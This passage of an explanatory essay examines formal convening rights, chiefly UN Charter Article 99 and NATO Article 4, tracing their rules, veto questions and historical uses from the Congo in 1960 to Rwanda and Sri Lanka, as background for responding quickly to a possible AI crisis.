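# Formal rights to convene international bodies: UN Article 99, NATO Article 4 and their use for an AI crisis

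## What a right to convene is, and the rules behind it

On 13 July 1960 UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld wrote to the president of the Security Council to request an urgent meeting on the Congo, a newly independent country where order was breaking down. He suggested 8.30 that evening. The Council met from 8.30 p.m. until 3.25 the next morning, according to the official record of its *873rd Meeting* (1960), and authorised military assistance to the Congolese government.

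Hammarskjöld had no vote in that room, but he had a convening right, which is a rule that lets a named official or state bring a matter before an international body and have it meet. His came from Article 99 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty. The best-known similar rule is Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, under which any member of NATO, the Western military alliance, can call the others to consult.

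People who worry about very fast AI development are interested in these rights because a crisis, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer stop or correct, might unfold over days, while treaty talks take years and summits are scheduled in advance. A rule already in force, which one official or government can use without first persuading the rest, looks like a quicker way to get states to meet.

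These rights give less than they may seem to, because raising a matter, meeting about it and deciding what to do are separate steps with separate rules. Raising a matter gives the body formal notice that a problem exists. At a meeting, the members discuss it. A decision requires enough of them to agree on what to do. In the Congo case, all three steps took one night. At the UN, the rules for these steps are in different documents. The Charter sets out who may raise a matter and how the Council votes. Whether anyone has to call a meeting depends on the Council's own rules of procedure, which the Council wrote and can change.

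### Who may raise a matter at the UN

Article 99 of the United Nations Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council's attention "any matter which in ..." international peace and security. On paper, this threshold is low, because nobody else has to share the Secretary-General's opinion, the threat can still lie in the future, and the matter doesn't have to be a dispute between governments.

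Under Article 35, any UN member may bring a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction or give rise to a dispute, to the attention of the Security Council or the General Assembly. A state outside the UN may bring only a dispute to which it is a party, and only if it first accepts the Charter's obligations on peaceful settlement. Unlike Article 99, Article 35 therefore requires some present or possible friction between states. The difference may matter little, since a government alarmed enough to go to the Council could probably point to some friction.

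Article 99 stands apart because an official holds the right. Hammarskjöld thought that this article, more than any other, had turned the Secretary-General from an administrator into someone with "an explicit political responsibility". *In Hindsight*, a commentary from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, quotes him and the commission that prepared the UN's launch. The commission expected the power to demand "the highest qualities of political judgment, tact and integrity". A Secretary-General also has some reason to be cautious about using it. Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government, but the General Assembly makes the appointment on the Security Council's recommendation, so the one official who can summon the Council needs its backing to get the post and to get a second term.

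### The Security Council, the veto and the procedural vote

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security. The Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists, impose sanctions, cut off a country's trade and communications and, if those measures fall short, use armed force. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, which is a large part of why governments care who can bring matters before it.

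A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes in favour and can be vetoed by any permanent member voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. China, France and the United Kingdom all abstained on the Congo resolution of July 1960, which passed by eight votes to none in what was then a Council of eleven, according to the United Nations' *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)*. For "procedural matters", the Charter requires any nine votes, so permanent members have no veto.

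Delegates at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drew up the Charter, disagreed seriously over what counted as procedure. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (Forde and Evatt, 1945), a top-secret cable from the Australian delegation dated 4 June, reported the Soviet view that the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute. On that reading, any one of five governments could have blocked discussion of a crisis, and a right to raise it would have been worth very little. Four days later, the Press Association's *Veto on Discussion* reported that the Soviet Union had given way.

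The governments that sponsored the conference set out the settlement in a joint statement, reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early voting practice. Under the statement, "no individual member of the Council can alone prevent consideration and discussion" of a dispute brought before it, but the veto applies after that. The sponsors reasoned that an investigation may aggravate a situation, and that once it is over the Council has to judge whether peace is in danger and, if so, take further steps. The great powers wanted a say at the start of this "chain of events", so the veto begins at the order to investigate, long before anyone proposes sanctions. This is a problem in a crisis where the facts are in doubt, because a permanent member may be able to block an inquiry even though it cannot block discussion. Members have not always accepted that the veto covers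 investigations. In 1948, they argued over whether setting up a fact-finding body on Czechoslovakia was a procedural matter, and so exempt from the veto.

Under the statement, if members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they vote on that first, and the veto applies to that vote. A permanent member could in principle block a finding that the question is procedural and so keep its veto over the question itself. The Council held several such double votes in its early years. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), the Council has since come to treat certain questions as procedural, including whether to convene a meeting, add an item to the agenda or invite someone to speak.

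Members usually settle procedural questions in private, so formal votes on them are uncommon. Security Council Report counts 160 between 1946 and 1991, followed by many years with none. They became more frequent again from December 2014. Of the twelve proposals that went to a procedural vote between then and February 2020, six failed and four passed with exactly nine votes, the minimum. Although the veto does not apply, any seven members can keep an item off the agenda by voting against it or abstaining, even if none of them is a permanent member. In some of these cases, nine or more Council members had signed the request in advance, which settled the result before the vote.

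### When the President must call a meeting

Article 99 only lets the Secretary-General bring a matter to the Council's attention. The duty to meet comes from *Chapter I* of the Council's Provisional Rules of Procedure, which date from 1946 and are still called provisional. Under Rule 2, the President of the Council, a post that rotates monthly among its members, "shall call a meeting" when any member asks for one. Rule 3 requires the President to do the same when the Secretary-General raises a matter under Article 99, when a state does so under Article 35, or when the General Assembly refers a question or draws attention to a dangerous situation.

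Sievers and Daws (2026), in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, emphasize the word "shall", which obliges the Council to convene once the Secretary-General acts under the article. Council members can obtain a meeting more easily, because Rule 2 sets no threshold for their requests and does not require them to be in writing. In November 2016, for example, France and the United Kingdom informally obtained an emergency session on Aleppo (Sievers and Daws, *France, United Kingdom call for meeting on Syria without formal request*).

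The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website that accompanies Sievers and Daws's handbook, points out that the duty to meet on an Article 99 request appears only in Rule 3, not in the Charter. The Council can suspend its own rules, openly or simply by not following them, but it could not set aside a duty in the Charter. On this view, the Council acted within its rights in 1976, when Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim wrote to it about the civil war in Lebanon and it held no meeting in response. Rule 3 therefore protects a Secretary-General against a reluctant President or one hostile member, but it is much less useful when the Council's members generally prefer not to meet.

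### NATO: a duty to consult, and no votes

Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the members "will consult together whenever, in the opinion of any of them," a member's territory, independence or security is under threat. One member's opinion is enough, even if the threat is to another member. Because this duty is in the treaty itself, the members cannot drop it the way the Security Council can drop Rule 3. But the duty is only to consult. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* explains that once a member invokes the article, the allies discuss the issue, which may or may not lead to a joint decision or action.

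NATO members hold consultations under Article 4 in the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, where every member has a seat. The treaty requires the Council to be able to "meet promptly at any time". According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the national ambassadors meet at least once a week. Foreign ministers, defence ministers or heads of government sometimes meet in their place, and a decision has the same standing at every level. The ambassadors can meet within hours, but they act on instructions from their governments, so a new position may take longer if a government is still undecided.

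NATO makes decisions without a vote. By its own account, members consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all, and sometimes they agree to disagree. NATO's description of the Council uses the phrase "unanimity and common accord", but the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, written for the US Congress in 2003, distinguishes unanimity from consensus. Unanimity would require each government to state a vote in favour, whereas consensus allows an unenthusiastic government to let a decision pass by saying nothing. Any member can still block a decision. In the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members have that power, and only over decisions of substance.

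The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention consensus. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) describes it as a set of practices that NATO developed because the treaty sets no voting procedure. Some US senators unsuccessfully proposed abolishing the consensus rule in 2003, after the allies disagreed about the war in Iraq.

An older doubt concerns consultation itself. In April 1954 Canada proposed a resolution asking NATO governments to bring political developments to the Council more readily. The American representative, John Foster Dulles, supported it on the understanding that common sense would set the limits. He argued that a country with interests all over the world could not consult its allies in every case, and that in a sudden emergency it was more important to act than to discuss. NATO acknowledges in its own account that members could raise the same reservation today. It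 is a fair objection to any convening right, since preparing for a meeting leaves officials less time to deal with the crisis.

### Five questions to ask of any convening right

These rights are hard to compare by wording alone because each text omits something that another includes. Five questions help: who holds the right, what threshold applies, whether the body must meet, how soon it must do so, and what the meeting can decide.

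| | Article 99 | Article 35 and Rule 2 | NATO Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The UN Secretary-General | Any UN member (Article 35); any Council member (Rule 2) | Any NATO member |
| What threshold? | A matter that, in the Secretary-General's opinion, may threaten international peace and security | A dispute, or a situation that might cause friction (Article 35); none (Rule 2) | One member's opinion that an ally, or the member itself, is under threat |
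| Must the body meet? | Yes, under Rule 3, though the Council can suspend the rule | Yes, under Rules 2 and 3, with the same weakness | The members must consult |
| How soon? | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
| What can it decide? | Anything from a statement to binding sanctions or force; the veto applies to substance | The same, if the matter goes to the Security Council | Whatever no member blocks |

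The fourth row is surprising for rights that people associate with emergencies, because none of these texts entitles the person asking to a meeting by a particular hour. The Charter requires the Security Council to be able to function continuously, with every member represented at UN headquarters at all times, and the North Atlantic Treaty requires its council to be able to meet "promptly". Rule 1 of the Security Council's rules of procedure only limits the gap between meetings to fourteen days. Hammarskjöld's meeting was held at 8.30 because he proposed that time and the President agreed.

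## Uses of Article 99 before 2023, and why there were so few

Hammarskjöld's night meeting on the Congo is the clearest use of Article 99, and few other cases are nearly as clear. According to Sievers and Daws, totals for the article's uses range from four to more than a hundred, because people disagree about what counts as a use.

### What counts as a use

The low totals cover only explicit invocations, in which a Secretary-General cites Article 99. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter*, an explainer by law professor Uche Ewelukwa Ofodile, lists the Congo in 1960, Iran in 1979, Lebanon in 1989 and Gaza in 2023. Dorn (2004), in *Early and Late Warning by the UN Secretary-General of Threats to Peace*, lists the same cases up to 1989 and adds more than a dozen implicit invocations, in which a Secretary-General raised a threat with the Council without naming the article. A total above one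 hundred presumably includes many of the routine occasions when Secretaries-General told the Council that a situation was getting worse.

Even the few listed uses of Article 99 are not all clear-cut. Hammarskjöld did not mention the article in his letter on the Congo and named it only when he spoke that evening. In their letters of 1979 and 1989, Kurt Waldheim and Javier Pérez de Cuéllar referred to "my responsibility under the Charter". Pérez de Cuéllar described his letter as an invocation of Article 99 in a report later that year. The description of Waldheim's letter as an invocation came partly from other people, such as a delegate who said, according to a United Nations record, that he "was right to invoke Article 99".

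Sievers and Daws offer six tests for the doubtful cases:

- Did the Secretary-General use the language of Article 99?
- Did he later describe what he had done as a use of it?
- Was the matter new to the Council, or already on its agenda?
- Did he ask for a meeting or some other action?
- Did a state ask for a meeting at the same time?
- Did he speak or write, and if he wrote, did the UN publish the letter?

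Dorn gives most weight to whether the matter was new. He argues that in UN usage, bringing something to the Council's attention means putting a new item on its agenda, so a warning about a crisis already on the agenda does not count. A Secretary-General's later statements are weaker evidence. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, later claimed to have invoked the article over Korea in 1950, although the United States had asked for that meeting. Pérez de Cuéllar wrote in 1989 that Lebanon was his first invocation, but in his memoir he counted two others. Sievers and Daws take one of these to be his 1987 appeal over the war between Iran and Iraq, but nobody has identified the other.

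The most useful tests of what the right can achieve are whether the matter was new and whether only the Secretary-General had asked for a meeting. Together they show whether the Council met because of that request or would have met anyway. The Congo case clearly passes both. The Iran case is less convincing, because the hostage crisis was already world news and the Council's President had already made a public appeal about it.

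### The Congo, July 1960

Hammarskjöld toured Africa in January 1960 and concluded that the Congo was badly prepared for its independence from Belgium, due on 30 June. According to Dorn, Hammarskjöld sent a senior colleague, Ralph Bunche, to the independence ceremonies with deliberately vague instructions to stay available and report back. Disorder broke out within days. On 9 July Bunche cabled: "Powder keg here. But full explosion may be avoided." Belgium then sent in troops without the Congolese government's agreement. On 12 July the Congolese government cabled Hammarskjöld to ask for military help against the Belgian troops, and the next day he wrote to the Council's President.

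The Congolese leaders had addressed their cables to Hammarskjöld without mentioning the Council. According to the UN Security Council's record, this led to an argument as soon as the meeting opened. The Soviet representative, Sobolev, wanted to list the Congolese telegram on the agenda beside Hammarskjöld's letter because it accused Belgium of aggression. Hammarskjöld replied that the Congolese had not made this a Council matter, so it was not his place to do so, although the Council was free to. Lodge, for the United States, objected to one government speaking for another that was "perfectly capable" of asking for itself. Sobolev did not press the point, and the letter remained the only item of business. Hammarskjöld had used the letter to obtain a meeting and largely set its subject, which was what help to send.

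He told the Council that the Congo needed a working security administration of its own in the long run, and that he had already agreed to provide technical help with that. Until that help took effect, he recommended sending a military force. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1960, he proposed that the soldiers fire only in self-defence and take no side in internal conflicts. He also proposed to look first to African countries for troops and to take none from the Council's permanent members.

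Tunisia turned this into a draft resolution that also called on Belgium to withdraw. The Council rejected two Soviet amendments, to condemn "armed aggression" and demand an immediate withdrawal, by seven votes to two. It then adopted the Tunisian text as resolution 143, less than seven hours after the meeting opened.

Hammarskjöld promised that the first steps would follow "within the next couple of hours". Contingents began to arrive in the Congo in less than 48 hours, according to UN Peacekeeping. The force had 3,500 soldiers in the country by 20 July, more than 8,000 by 25 July, more than 11,000 by the end of the month and nearly 20,000 at its largest.

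The Council moved so quickly that its members had not agreed on what they were adopting. Before the meeting ended, the American representative linked the Belgian withdrawal to the arrival of UN troops, and Sobolev answered that the text contained no such link. Italy's representative said he had voted in favour despite misgivings because the matter was urgent. The Council had to return to the subject on 20 July and 8 August to settle how fast Belgium must leave and whether UN troops should enter Katanga, a province whose leaders had declared secession and threatened to resist the troops. The force stayed until June 1964. By then Patrice Lumumba, the country's first elected prime minister, had been assassinated, and Hammarskjöld had died in a plane crash on his way to ceasefire talks.

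A slower Council might have written a clearer mandate, but the country was already falling apart and the troops would have arrived later. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The Congolese government wanted help, Belgium said it would leave once the UN could keep order, both superpowers voted in favour, and Hammarskjöld had his own representative in the country. Later cases lacked at least one of these conditions.

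### Appeals from 1961 to 1989

The table gives the time from each appeal to a formal meeting and to a resolution.

| Case | Appeal | Days to a meeting | Days to a resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1960 | Letter, 13 July | 0 | 1 |
| Tunisia, 1961 | Speech, 22 July | Council already meeting | 0 |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Confidential memorandum, 20 July | More than four months | No agreed action when war began |
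| Cyprus, 1974 | Letter, 16 July | 0 | 4 |
| Lebanon, 1976 | Unpublished letter, 30 March | No meeting that year | None |
| Iran, 1979 | Letter, 25 November | 2 | 9 |
| Lebanon, 1989 | Letter, 15 August | 0 | None; a statement instead |

In July 1961, French and Tunisian forces were fighting around Bizerte, a Tunisian city with a French naval base, and Tunisia had already brought the matter to the Council. At the second meeting, Hammarskjöld cited his obligations under Article 99 and appealed for an immediate ceasefire, without waiting for members to agree on everything else. The Council voted for one by ten to none, with France refusing to take part. Hammarskjöld used Article 99 to hurry a decision, since he did not need it to get a meeting. Strict counts leave this case out, even though he cited the article explicitly, because the matter was already before the Council.

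Cyprus is doubtful for similar reasons. On 15 July 1974 the Greek Cypriot National Guard overthrew the island's president, and the next day Waldheim asked for a meeting to pass on what UN staff there had told him. The Council met that same day, but Cyprus was already on its agenda and the Cypriot representative had also sent a request. Despite the prompt meeting and the presence of UN peacekeepers on the island, the Council did not pass a resolution calling for a ceasefire until 20 July, the day Turkey invaded.

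U Thant, Secretary-General from 1961 to 1971, got a much weaker response from the Council over East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Pakistani army had tried to suppress an independence movement there, driving millions of refugees into India. On 20 July 1971 Thant sent the Council a confidential memorandum warning that the conflict could spread across the subcontinent. He later called it "an implied invocation of Article 99". It was the earliest and most accurate of these warnings, but neither India nor Pakistan wanted political intervention, and the Soviet Union backed India while the United States backed Pakistan. The Council's members ignored the memorandum, even after Thant made it public a few weeks later, and did not meet until India and Pakistan went to war in December.

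The Iranian case shows that long delays can follow a prompt first meeting. Students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Waldheim wrote to the Council three weeks later, and it met on 27 November. Iran then asked for a pause to cover two holy days and give its foreign minister time to reach New York, and the members agreed to wait until the evening of 1 December, according to a note by the Council's President (UN Security Council (1979)). On 30 November, Iran told the President that it would not attend, according to the UN Security Council's record of 1 December. On 4 December the members unanimously adopted resolution 457, which called for the release of the hostages. Waldheim flew to Tehran at the end of the month with a four-point proposal but returned without success, and the hostages were held for 444 days in total.

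Waldheim tried a more cautious approach when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. He first asked only that Council members consult each other, which they did at once. When the fighting continued, he wrote again to suggest that the Council take up the matter "with the utmost urgency". But Mexico and Norway made the request that led to the formal meeting of 26 September. Seven years later, with the war still going on, Pérez de Cuéllar called on the Council to consult, perhaps at the level of foreign ministers, about ending it. By his own account, the Council responded with a unanimous resolution ordering a ceasefire.

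Pérez de Cuéllar's letter of 15 August 1989, about the shelling and fighting in and around Beirut, is the last accepted use of Article 99 before Gaza. The Council met late that night and issued a statement calling for a "total and immediate cease-fire". JURIST, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Pérez de Cuéllar and most of the members had wanted a resolution, but that Algeria blocked one to avoid implying criticism of the Arab League, which had just given up its own mediation. Algeria had no veto, so the other members probably preferred a weaker text that everyone could accept to a stronger one passed on a divided vote. Tollast, in *What is UN Article 99*, thinks the fact-finding mission that followed "almost certainly" helped the peace agreement later that year, but offers no evidence.

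Each time the Council responded directly to a letter with a meeting, it met within two days. Most of the delay came before the letter was sent, as in Iran, or between the meeting and a decision. When members did not want to meet, they could leave the matter alone for months.

### The unpublished letter of 1976

Lebanon had been in civil war since 1975. On 30 March 1976 Waldheim wrote to the Council's President, Thomas Boya of Benin, that without a ceasefire the war might become a threat to international peace. He wrote that the scale of the tragedy made it "now incumbent on me to draw the attention of the Council" to Lebanon. He did not ask for a meeting, and the UN did not publish the letter.

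The news reached the press anyway. JTA's *Waldheim Issues Appeal to Security Council on Situation in Lebanon*, written the same day, reported that members were already consulting about a possible meeting and quoted a UN spokesman as saying the letter was in accordance with Article 99.

Whether Waldheim named the article himself is less certain. *In 1976, Waldheim wrote an unpublished letter on Lebanon citing Art. 99* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reported that he had explicitly noted his authority under it. Their 2026 account, which quotes the letter from the UN archives, states that he only seemed to imply it. The later version is probably right, because it fits an explanation that the *New York Times* gave at the time. The newspaper suggested that Arab governments had made clear they opposed "internationalizing" the war, and that Waldheim avoided citing Article 99 because doing so would have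 obliged the Council to hold a formal meeting.

If Waldheim did name Article 99, the Council set aside its duty to meet under Rule 3. If he did not, his letter was only information, and the President had no duty to act on it. In that case Waldheim had given up his only means of forcing a meeting, presumably hoping that a softer approach would persuade the members to act, which it did not. Syrian forces entered Lebanon on 9 April, and in June Syria accepted an Arab League peacekeeping force, but the war kept getting worse. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year. No member obtained one under Rule 2 either, so Waldheim was not the only one holding back. He did not mention the letter in that year's annual report or in his memoirs.

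Hammarskjöld had also avoided the article once, in September 1959, for a different reason. When Laos accused North Vietnam of aggression, he asked the Council's President to call an urgent meeting. The United States wanted the Council to send a fact-finding body and to treat that decision as procedural, so that the Soviet Union could not veto it. According to Dorn, Hammarskjöld told the meeting that he was not invoking Article 99, because doing so would have made the matter substantive. The Council set up the body over Soviet objections, and the body later reported that Laos had overstated its case. Invoking the article may therefore make a matter harder to investigate, by exposing the decision to investigate to a veto.

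### Why Secretaries-General held back

The article's early supporters hoped it would be used more boldly. In 1943 the British politician Lord Cranborne argued that states, especially small ones, raise the alarm too late because they find it embarrassing to accuse a neighbour, whereas an international official could speak up early. Yet Dorn finds that the Secretary-General gave the Council a formal early warning in fewer than one in twenty of the conflicts in which he intervened during the UN's first fifty years.

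The first reason Sievers and Daws give is political capital. Because the article is so rarely used, each use is a dramatic step that a Secretary-General cannot often repeat. This explanation is partly circular, since more frequent use would make each use less dramatic, and the cases give it little support. Waldheim was rebuffed over Lebanon only months before he hoped to be reappointed, but he got his second term and went back to the Council about Lebanon in 1978, Iran in 1979 and the Iran-Iraq war in 1980.

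The fear of looking powerless is a better-supported explanation. Several governments urged Thant to invoke Article 99 over Biafra, the region whose attempt to secede from Nigeria led to war from 1967 to 1970. He refused, saying that nothing could be "more divisive or useless" than doing so when the Council had no real chance of agreeing on anything helpful. The Council's response to his memorandum in 1971 supported his view. But a Secretary-General who follows Thant's rule will mostly bring the Council matters that it was ready to take up anyway, which defeats much of the purpose of having an independent person raise the alarm. Agreement also doesn't guarantee results, as the resolution on Iran was unanimous but ineffective.

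An invocation can also look like a public complaint that the Council has neglected its job, and this explains more of the record than any other reason on the list. Dorn argues that the major powers raise threats themselves when they want the Council to discuss them, so when they stay silent, they usually don't want a discussion. A Secretary-General who insists will annoy the governments whose help he needs. This explanation fits East Pakistan well, and also Lebanon in 1976 if regional governments are counted along with the major powers. It also helps explain why the Congo went differently, since neither superpower objected to the meeting.

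The Secretary-General also seldom knows more than those governments do. Lie learned of the invasion of South Korea from an American official. When Lie offered to invoke Article 99, the official told him that Washington was going to call a meeting itself. Hammarskjöld was in a stronger position over the Congo because Bunche was reporting to him directly. Dorn adds that Secretaries-General often prefer a state to ask for the meeting, because a government that has done so has more reason to help with the response.

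There is less evidence that publicity spoils quiet diplomacy. Thant believed in working privately, and in 1971 he was in almost daily contact with India and Pakistan. But his private memorandum achieved no more than the published version, so publicity had little to spoil. Publicity may have harmed diplomacy in other crises, but this would be hard to detect because the private talks that a Secretary-General protects by staying silent are seldom on the public record.

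Charges of double standards are even harder to find before 2023. A Secretary-General who invokes the article for one war may be asked why he did not invoke it for another, but the example Sievers and Daws give is Gaza, where some people asked why Sudan had not received the same treatment. The accepted uses were roughly a decade or more apart, so earlier Secretaries-General had less reason to worry about the comparison.

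These reasons don't explain why explicit invocations stopped after 1989, just as the Cold War was ending and the Council found it easier to agree. The best explanation is the growth of informal channels. Dorn notes that most Council meetings since 1988 have been held in private, where the Secretary-General or a representative can pass on news every day. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Kofi Annan and Ban Ki-moon, who held the post from 1992 to 2016, never formally invoked Article 99.

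Secretaries-General could often get a similar result without invoking Article 99. On 14 July 1993 Boutros-Ghali wrote that events around a bridge and an airport in Croatia deserved the Security Council's "urgent attention". The Council met the next day, with his letter as the only sub-item on its agenda, and issued a statement of concern. When Annan arranged an extra briefing on the Middle East in April 2002, his spokesman said this came under Article 99, but that "it's a phone call and not a formal letter any more". Annan, however, wrote that he had never found it necessary to use the article.

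A phone call works only if Council members are willing to listen, and outsiders can't tell what warning the members received. Security Council Report's *Article 99 and Providing the Security Council with Early Warning* describes the Council's attempt to make informal warnings routine. In November 2010 the United Kingdom, as President, started "horizon-scanning" briefings, at which the UN's political chief could raise any situation that worried the Secretariat, whether or not it was on the agenda. For fourteen months they took place every month except when the United States held the presidency. Some of the countries discussed and several Council members objected, and the briefings ended after December 2013.

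Governments resented the horizon-scanning briefings even though they were regular, which counts against Dorn's remedy of having the Secretary-General issue warnings so regularly that no government can take one as a special reproach. Security Council Report draws a different lesson and sees a case for using Article 99 more, because members may not agree to discuss a new conflict if someone has to ask them first.

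### Rwanda, 1994

Critics who think Secretaries-General have been too cautious usually cite Rwanda, where Hutu extremists organised the killing of more than half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. Boutros-Ghali did not invoke Article 99 as security there collapsed, although the UN had received specific warnings.

Early in 1994 a militia leader told the UN peacekeeping force in Rwanda that senior figures in the government were planning to slaughter Tutsis. The force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, asked UN headquarters for permission to give the informer and his family asylum. Headquarters refused, and did not help find another country that would take them. About three months later the killers carried out the plan almost as the informer had described. The plan included driving out the Belgian peacekeepers, the best equipped in the force. Rwandan soldiers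 disarmed and killed ten of them, and Belgium withdrew the rest.

A letter under Article 99 would have fit the strict definition poorly, because Rwanda was not a new item for the Council, which already had a peacekeeping force there. The closer precedent is Hammarskjöld's speech on Tunisia, which urged a Council that already knew about the crisis to act quickly. A letter might have put the informer's account formally before the members and made it harder for them to claim ignorance later. Dorn's argument about the major powers gives reason to doubt that they would have sent more troops.

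The earlier failure was inside the UN. Dorn writes that the Secretariat in New York did not heed signals from its own peacekeepers and did not investigate important leads. The UN's later report on Rwanda called for a better capacity to analyse information about possible conflicts and respond to it. A Secretary-General can make little use of the right to warn the Council if his staff have not recognised the danger or told him about it.

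An internal review of the UN's later failure in Sri Lanka also found that clear, formal early warning had been missing. Ban had briefed the Council on Sri Lanka once, informally, and had not used Article 99. The reviewers recommended "more regular and explicit use" of the power to convene the Council.

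## The Secretary-General's power to investigate and warn without invoking Article 99

The review of the UN's failure in Sri Lanka called for Secretaries-General to invoke Article 99 more openly. For most of the UN's history, they have used the article more quietly, as a basis for sending people to find out what is happening and warning Council members in private.

### From a right to warn to a power to find out

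No article of the Charter says that the Secretary-General may investigate a conflict. The case for such a power starts from the words "in his opinion" in Article 99. The argument is that the Secretary-General needs facts to form a responsible opinion on what threatens peace, so the governments that granted a right to warn must also have granted the means of deciding when a warning is due. Dorn (1995), in *Keeping Watch for Peace*, writes that Secretaries-General have read Article 99 in this way to justify wide-ranging inquiries and "good offices", the diplomatic term for a neutral party's help in settling a dispute.

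The argument is strong for inquiries. A Secretary-General who could warn but not ask questions would know only what governments chose to pass on, so giving the right to warn to an independent official would have little point. The argument is weaker for good offices, since a Secretary-General can form an opinion about a war without trying to end it. It also establishes only what the Secretary-General may do, as Article 99 does not oblige any government to answer questions or admit an envoy.

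The power matters because a Secretary-General who starts an inquiry independently needs no Council vote and so avoids the veto. Dorn describes the Soviet Union's "steadfast opposition" over several decades to fact-finding that escaped the veto.

Trygve Lie made an early, modest use of the power in June 1950. When he heard that fighting had broken out in Korea, he telegraphed the UN commission there for a report and had the reply circulated to the Council. Dorn calls this a "late" warning because it came half a day after North Korea attacked, but thinks it still encouraged a prompt response. Sievers and Daws suggest that Lie meant this episode when he later claimed to have invoked Article 99.

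Hammarskjöld made more deliberate use of the article in 1958, after British troops entered Jordan and American troops entered Lebanon. The General Assembly asked him to make practical arrangements to uphold the Charter's purposes in both countries, and he planned to station a representative in Amman, the Jordanian capital. *Article 99*, a United Nations study of the article's use in those years, quotes his report, which said the representative's findings would stay confidential unless Hammarskjöld decided that a case called for "stronger measures than diplomatic démarches" (formal approaches to a government). He could then publish them as a basis for action by the Assembly or the Security Council. He added that serious findings might indicate a threat "in the sense of Article 99", and that this possibility gave the arrangement more weight.

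A government that knew the envoy's next report might go to the Council had some reason to be careful, so Article 99 could have an effect without anyone invoking it. According to the same study, nobody invoked it between September 1956 and September 1959. But the Amman post is imperfect evidence for an implied power, because the Assembly had asked for the arrangements. Ralph Bunche's mission to the Congo in 1960 is a better example, since Hammarskjöld sent him without any such request. Bunche read out a message offering UN development assistance at the independence celebrations and stayed on to discuss it, which gave him an uncontroversial reason to be in the country when the army mutinied.

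### The 1991 declaration on fact-finding

On 9 December 1991 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration that put much of this practice in writing. It defines fact-finding as "any activity designed to obtain detailed knowledge of the relevant facts" that UN bodies need for their work on a dispute or situation. It also asks the Secretary-General to monitor international peace and security "regularly and systematically" to give early warning. Such monitoring goes well beyond single missions requested by a state or a UN body.

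However, an Assembly declaration does not bind governments, and Dorn notes that this one does not let the Secretary-General assign blame. The word "facts" is a further restriction, because in international diplomacy, he writes, a fact is a statement that "cannot be easily contested". An envoy can establish where a tank is, and perhaps which policy put it there. It is much harder to prove what a country's leaders intend to do with it, but early warnings often depend on knowing their intentions. Secretaries-General who wait for firm evidence will tend to warn late, and Dorn reports that critics fault them more often for excessive caution than for getting facts wrong.

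### An intelligence role that states never granted

The main objection to the implied power is that the Secretary-General often needs what many people would call intelligence, and governments never agreed to let the office collect it. UN officials avoid the word because, according to a handbook for UN peacekeepers quoted by Dorn, it "implies undercover activities and the use of covert means". No UN body or member state has authorised the Secretary-General to collect information secretly or illegally.

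The unanimous vote of 1991 partly answers this objection, because governments that endorsed regular monitoring can hardly say they never accepted it. But they endorsed only open methods. The Secretary-General can read reports, question officials and visit places where the host government allows it. A government may offer secret material, but it will choose what to share, and the Secretary-General may not be free to show it to anyone else.

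In his 1991 annual report, the Secretary-General called the information available to him "wholly inadequate". Dorn proposed a unit of experts in the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, that would receive regular satellite images of trouble spots. He also thought states should eventually give up the right to refuse the Secretary-General's inspections of certain kinds of dispute on their territory. They have not done so, and a government with something to hide can usually keep an envoy out.

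UN inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War went much further. The Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The commission used American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and received intelligence from governments. Its analysis became so good that those governments were eager to see the results. UNSCOM had a binding Council decision behind it and equipment on loan from a major power, neither of which is available to a Secretary-General relying on Article 99 alone. Commercial satellite images are far easier to buy than they were in 1995, but they would show little of a crisis inside a laboratory or a computer network.

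### Early-warning offices and the governments that resisted them

Secretaries-General have tried several times to build a better warning system. In 1985 Pérez de Cuéllar told the Council that crises often reached it "too late for preventive action", according to Security Council Report, and suggested that it keep the world "under continuing survey". Two years later he opened an Office for Research and the Collection of Information within the Secretariat. Boutros-Ghali closed it in 1992 as part of a reorganisation, although he asked for more fact-finding that same year, partly to meet his responsibilities under Article 99. In 2000 a panel on peace operations led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, proposed a new unit for information and analysis. Governments did not approve it, partly because some feared it would become an intelligence service.

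In late 2013, as the horizon-scanning briefings were ending, the Secretariat started Rights Up Front, an initiative to connect its human rights work with its work on security and development. The plan called for earlier and franker briefings to the Council, including formal sessions under Article 99. The Secretariat also began "situational awareness" briefings, held outside the Council's chambers. Governments again objected to being discussed. Security Council Report describes these efforts as short-lived and judges that the extra attention to human rights did not seem to lead to more warnings.

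Yet the same governments kept endorsing early warning in general terms. In 2014, Security Council resolution 2171 encouraged the Secretary-General to bring threats to the Council's attention under Article 99. Dorn's account of fact-finding helps explain the contradiction. Once the UN establishes the facts, people expect it to act, and its members are not always ready to. Governments can support a general resolution without committing themselves to act in a particular crisis, but an office that issues warnings every month will eventually name a government or one of its friends.

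### Phone calls, lunches and letters

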